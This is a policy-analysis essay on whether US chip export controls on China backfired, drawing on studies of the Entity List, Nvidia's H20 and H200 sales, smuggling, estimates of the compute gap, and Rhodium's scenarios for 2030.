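Investors expected business to move from American suppliers to Chinese ones. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, measured share prices from ten days before a listing to ten days after it. Relative to what market movements would have predicted, Chinese suppliers of the listed firms gained 3.48 percent and American suppliers lost 2.93 percent.

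In 2007, before the Big Fund existed, the US restricted exports to China of some goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had proposed to restrict 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, using data up to 2013. The restriction raised the affected firms' research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled. So export controls can stimulate Chinese innovation without Made in China 2025, although the 2007 rule was much narrower than recent controls.

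Studies of the Entity List disagree about whether listed firms innovate more:

- Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that listing increased research spending and patent applications among companies traded on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022.
- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant increase in research spending. The listed firms' assets shrank, which can make research look larger in studies that measure it as a share of assets.
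- Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality. The firms that lost most had worked with American inventors. Patenting rose modestly among Chinese firms in the fields whose technology the listed firms' fields draw on.

Listing may hurt the listed firm but help Chinese companies that can supply it, which would reconcile much of this evidence. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) find evidence of the harm to listed firms in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*. They estimate that listing cut firms' revenue by 58 percent and employment by 33 percent, though it did not significantly affect their solvency. Listed firms found new suppliers, but on average they did not recover the business they had lost.

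None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 rules. Those rules applied to every advanced fab in China, so no unrestricted advanced fabs exist there for comparison.

### Would continued sales have kept China dependent?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, used the critics' reasoning to argue for selling to China. If losing American supplies makes Chinese firms buy Chinese products, then selling to them should keep them dependent on American ones. Developers who can get Nvidia chips have little reason to leave its CUDA software, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers to fund the development of its next chip. In April 2026 Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also had a commercial interest in the sales.

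By then Washington had already reopened the market twice. It first did so with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. In April 2025 the US government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 in China, which amounted to a ban. (ITIF dates the ban to January.) Huawei's Ascend 910C benefited almost immediately. Washington allowed sales again in July, but Nvidia reported halting H20 production in August because of pushback from the Chinese government. Beijing reportedly barred Chinese technology companies from buying the chip from September, citing cybersecurity.

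The second reopening, in January 2026, covered the far more powerful H200. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Beijing urged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", as CSIS reported, and planned to cap imports. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar 2026) reported that by July Beijing was considering letting in 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese firms had requested. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

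Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November after selling $2.4 billion worth, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It still had American approval to sell them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia halted the shipments itself, days after Huang's resignation, so the halt is poor evidence of what Chinese buyers wanted.

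Supporters of the controls take the episode as proof that selling chips to China doesn't make it dependent on them, since Beijing turned away chips it could have had. Critics answer that the controls had already destroyed China's trust in American suppliers. The H20 supports their argument, because Washington banned it and then allowed it again within about three months. Triolo expected Chinese AI companies to want H200s but also to prepare for another reversal.

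Chinese companies and their government wanted different things, though both sides of the debate tend to treat China as a single buyer. The companies asked for more than 400,000 H200s, and a report that ByteDance would order $5.7 billion worth of Ascend chips turned out to be false. Huang seems to have been right about his customers, but their government could overrule them. Nobody can tell from this episode whether the government would have overruled them without six years of restrictions.

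The years before 2019 fit Huang's claim better, since Chinese firms kept buying American technology despite state pressure. But lifting the controls now would not necessarily bring that dependence back. Triolo argues that relaxing the controls on chipmaking tools is the only way Washington can hold back Chinese toolmakers. The H200 case counts against his argument, because Beijing could limit imports of American tools just as it limited imports of those American chips.

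### Motive and time

Other critics accept that the controls pushed Huawei to replace American technology, but blame the design of the early controls, which gave Huawei a strong motive and left it time to prepare. CSIS reports that Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling Huawei many advanced chips after May 2019, because they made those chips outside the United States. The May 2020 rule still let Huawei buy other companies' chips, which it stockpiled in huge quantities until August. It then sold its budget phone brand Honor and saved the stockpile for network equipment and premium phones.

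Licences also left gaps in the controls. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Washington approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. These are the values of permitted sales, and actual sales may have been lower.

SMIC benefited from the wording of its listing too. The Commerce Department would refuse licences by default only for tools "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and few tools met that test because almost all of them can also make 14-nanometre chips. Suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, which the department frequently approved. Some American companies didn't need a licence because they built their machines in Singapore or Malaysia. CSIS concludes that SMIC could legally buy all the equipment it needed for 7-nanometre chips, which it was selling by July 2022.

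The restriction on EUV lithography was much tighter. ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China when the US reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government in early 2020, and Chinese fabs still have no EUV machine in production. Advocates of stricter controls would expect this result, but EUV machines are also the hardest to copy, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Stricter controls in 2019 would have given Huawei just as much reason to replace American technology, but they would have left it with a smaller stockpile and SMIC with fewer machines to make the replacements with. But the United States could not have closed every gap alone. Crosignani and colleagues point out that Chinese firms bought more from ASML for years before the Dutch government restricted the company's other advanced machines. ITIF calls the campaign against Huawei self-defeating, but it doesn't reject export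 controls altogether. It wants the United States to apply them jointly with allies or not at all, and thinks Washington might have been able to cripple Huawei in the late 2000s or early 2010s.

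## Whether the replacement defeats the purpose of the controls

Even if the controls caused much of the replacement, they have backfired only if they left the United States further from the goal of the controls. Critics worry that American firms have lost sales that funded research, and that China will end up with an AI chip industry that Washington cannot restrict. Supporters reply that American chipmakers' research has kept growing while Chinese AI developers run short of chips.

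### What American suppliers lost

ITIF's figure of at least $33 billion in lost sales between 2021 and 2024 depends mostly on the assumptions that American suppliers received 33 percent of Huawei's operating costs before the controls and 15 percent afterwards. The 15 percent figure is a guess, because the Commerce Department doesn't publish the licences it granted in those years. Anecdotal evidence pointed to 5 to 10 percent, but ITIF chose a higher share to keep its estimate of the loss low.

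ITIF then modelled four scenarios for what Huawei would have bought without the controls. It assumed that Huawei's sales either followed their actual course or grew at the average rate of Alphabet, Apple, Ericsson, Nokia and Microsoft. It also assumed that the American share of Huawei's costs either stayed at 33 percent or, because Huawei was already leaving its American suppliers, fell to zero by 2027.

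The estimated cost to American firms depends heavily on the assumption about suppliers. If the American share had fallen in a straight line from 2020, it would have been about 14 percent by 2024, slightly less than the 15 percent ITIF thinks the suppliers actually kept. With Huawei's sales unchanged, the controls would have cost American firms nothing that year.

The starting share of 33 percent also looks too high. ITIF itself reports that US exports to Huawei were just over $11 billion when it was listed, but a third of the costs of a company with more than $100 billion in revenue should be far higher. Goods that American firms made abroad may explain part of the difference. But if $11 billion a year was all they sold to Huawei, a fall from 33 to 15 percent would have cost them about $24 billion over four years, assuming Huawei's spending stayed flat.

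The loss varied by supplier. Huawei provided 13 percent of revenue at the memory maker Micron in early 2019 and at Qorvo, which makes radio chips, but only 3 to 4 percent at Texas Instruments.

ITIF's best example of lasting damage is Teradyne, an American maker of machines that test finished chips. Teradyne and its Japanese rival Advantest together hold 80 to 90 percent of the market in many segments. The US controls stopped Teradyne from supplying Huawei but left Advantest free to do so, and Huawei switched to Advantest. Advantest's world market share rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024, a gain roughly equal to Teradyne's loss. Advantest also increased its research spending by about half, while Teradyne's fell in real terms.

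A shift of 15 percentage points is a lot to attribute to one customer, though. Teradyne's revenue peaked at $3.7 billion in 2021, the year after the August 2020 rule, before falling to $2.7 billion in 2023. Still, in this case the controls seem to have taken business from an American firm without depriving Huawei of anything.

The losses extend beyond Huawei's suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that when a Chinese customer of an American firm was put on a restriction list, the firm's share price fell by 2.5 percent relative to what market movements predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 in the sample lost $130 billion. These losses can't be added to ITIF's figures, which measure lost sales. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent compared with similar firms. Over the next three years, the suppliers gained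 no significant number of new customers at home or in allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods.

But their capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that they still saw good reasons to invest. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* divides the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks into those whose managers had told investors that the controls affected them and those whose managers had not. In the two years after Huawei's listing, both groups spent about 30 percent more on research than in the previous two years. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the October 2022 rules, research spending rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and 27 percent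 at the others.

The controls can hardly have caused that 68 percent. The companies they hit hardest sell AI chips and the equipment to make them, and demand for both was booming, according to the study. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, which favours firms that had done well. The study therefore can't show how much research there would have been without the controls, but it does make it hard to argue that they have shrunk American chip research.

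Nvidia is also less exposed to lost Chinese sales because it can barely meet American demand. Chips it doesn't sell in China can go to American data centres, whereas a supplier of ordinary phone parts has no such excess demand. The remaining worry, raised in CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, is that lost market share could eventually undermine American firms by reducing the revenue they have for the next generation of technology. Two or three years of data can't settle that. So far the evidence shows a real cost to American suppliers, but not a loss of technical lead.

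### How far Chinese AI chips are behind

The controls did serious damage to Huawei. Its revenue fell by about 28.5 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor. Its share of phone sales in China dropped from 38 percent in 2020 to about 5 percent a year later, and HiSilicon's share of the world's phone processors fell from 16 percent in mid-2020 to zero in mid-2022. Both shares have partly recovered, and Huawei spent record sums on research in 2023 and 2024. But Huawei's phone business is a poor guide to whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI, which depends on how much computing power Chinese developers can get.

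McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, estimated this in December 2025 by multiplying the number of chips that Huawei and Nvidia would make by the performance of each chip. He took the performance figures from the companies' own published plans. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. To be generous to Huawei, one of his cases assumes twice the highest public estimates of its 2025 production and rapid growth afterwards:

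| Year | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips, generous case | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 0.8 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 4 million | 2% |

With his middle estimates of Huawei's production, the share is under 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027.

Estimates from 2026 are similar. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit its main ways of expanding. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

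Huawei plans to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It has advertised clusters of 15,488 chips, but in September 2026 it shelved their sale abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The shortage also explains how Huawei can do well in China while the country falls behind. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two firms were gaining on Nvidia, but a large share of a market that is short of chips may still be a small amount of computing power.

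The most relevant comparison for the question of backfire is with the chips China could have bought. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue there. McGuire calculated that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, modelled sales of the B30A, a more advanced chip that Nvidia designed for China but Washington did not approve for sale there. It estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips got through, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A. In the most extreme export scenario, China would obtain slightly more than the United States. These estimates are the closest available to a counterfactual, and they suggest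 that the controls have kept a great deal of computing power from Chinese firms.

They exaggerate the effect, however, because many American chips did get through. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships its servers, while China records where its imports were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. China's figure for server imports from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for server exports to China. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

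Chinese firms use smuggled American chips and rent others abroad, so comparing Huawei's chip production with Nvidia's makes the gap between Chinese and American AI developers look much wider than it is. The smuggling and renting show that Chinese firms can get around the controls, but also that they still want American chips, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has already replaced them.

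### The shortage of November 2026

The new rule on rented chips quickly showed how much Chinese firms still needed them. Overseas data centres supplied about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected this supply to nearly triple by the end of 2027, from the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100s to 2.8 million.

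Two days after the US announced the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's AI model. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

Chinese chipmakers couldn't fill the gap. SMIC was already running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek had to wait more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank Investment Banking Group, told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

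Washington was only partly responsible for the shortage. Beijing had reportedly withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China. The shortage is still good evidence that seven years of replacement had not made Chinese AI developers independent. But it also gave them a stronger reason to become independent, and the Chinese chips they buy in the meantime help fund the development of later ones.

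### A delay followed by a rival

Most critics accept that the controls hurt China in the short run, but their argument is about the longer term. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Some supporters concede part of this. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* defends the controls while admitting that they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

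Controls that only delayed China would still be a temporary success. To argue that they backfire, critics add that the United States loses leverage. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) argues that Washington could have threatened to cut off chips in response to armed aggression by China, and that a self-sufficient China would have no reason to fear such a threat. Chip sales would also have given American firms money for research, which now goes to their Chinese rivals. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* warns that a competitive Huawei could build complete AI systems for other countries and shut out American suppliers.

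Huawei lacks chips to export, so the Brookings scenario is a worry for later years. The argument about leverage is stronger, because a threat to stop selling works only while China is buying. But it holds only if China would have stayed dependent had sales continued, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 makes that doubtful. The United States also still has some leverage, since Tencent and Alibaba would otherwise have had little reason to worry about a new American rule in 2026. To keep that leverage, Washington would have to supply Chinese developers with the computing power that the controls are meant to deny them.

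### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, quantifies this trade-off by estimating the compute gap in 2030 under a looser and a stricter policy. The gap is the ratio of AI computing power installed in the United States to that available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under the looser policy, Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, it cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap also depends on how fast China's own chip production grows.

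| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

For any given speed of Chinese production, the strict policy leaves a wider gap. Critics would object that strict controls make Chinese firms build faster. But even if production grows slowly under the looser policy and fast under the strict one, the gap in 2030 is 5x under both, and the gap in 2027 is 12x under the strict policy and 7x under the looser one. This comparison, which is inferred from Rhodium's figures and is not one of its stated findings, implies that strict controls would backfire by 2030 only if they sped up Chinese production by more than the difference between Rhodium's slow and fast cases.

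The looser policy still includes controls, so the comparison is better evidence about whether to tighten them now than about whether the United States should have imposed them at all. Rhodium also thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely, because Washington is too worried about Chinese retaliation to commit to strict enforcement.

The other limit is that the figures end in 2030, when the gap is the same on both paths but shrinking faster on the strict one. Between 2027 and 2030, it falls from 12x to 5x on the strict path and from 7x to 5x on the looser one. If both trends continued for another three years, the gap in 2033 would be about 2x on the strict path and 3.6x on the looser one. This is not a forecast, but it shows how the strict policy could look better until 2030 and worse soon afterwards.

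On the looser path, Chinese firms would rent much of their computing power from American companies, and Washington could still cut them off. On the strict path with fast growth, more of that computing power would come from chips made in China. Goujon and colleagues argue that a protected home market and vast production capacity give China an advantage of scale that the United States can match only with its allies. If they are right, a Chinese chip industry that had caught up technically could be very hard to compete with in the 2030s.

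### Whether the next few years are decisive

The value of a lead until 2030 depends on how AI develops in that time. The debate in late 2026 centres on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group writes that models can't yet build their successors without human help, but may be getting close. If they get there, the leading country might improve its models so quickly that nobody could catch up. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a similar belief among strategic planners, that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence will dominate for a century. On this view, a wide gap in 2027 matters far more than a narrow one in 2033, and the controls would be worth having even if they helped create a strong Chinese chip industry.

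Anthropic, the American AI developer, wants the lead for a different reason. Its chief executive has argued for limits on how fast companies develop the most advanced models, because of the dangers. According to Rhodium, the United States could accept such limits only if China slowed down as well. The controls would then provide time for caution, which would be useful even if the lead later disappeared.

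Huang and others expect self-improvement to be one more step in the normal development of AI. There is some evidence that leads don't last. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He uses this to argue against dropping safety rules to win a race, but it is also a problem for supporters of the controls, since Chinese developers came that close with much less computing power. A supporter can reply that computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, so a country with an equally good model and a fifth of the chips could put far fewer AI systems to work.

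If the effects of AI spread over decades, the critics' case becomes much stronger, because the 2030s would matter as much as the years before. But Beijing has been trying since at least 2014 to build an industry that rivals America's. Even if it has one in 2035, critics who say the controls backfired would still have to show that it would have arrived later, or remained weaker, without them.
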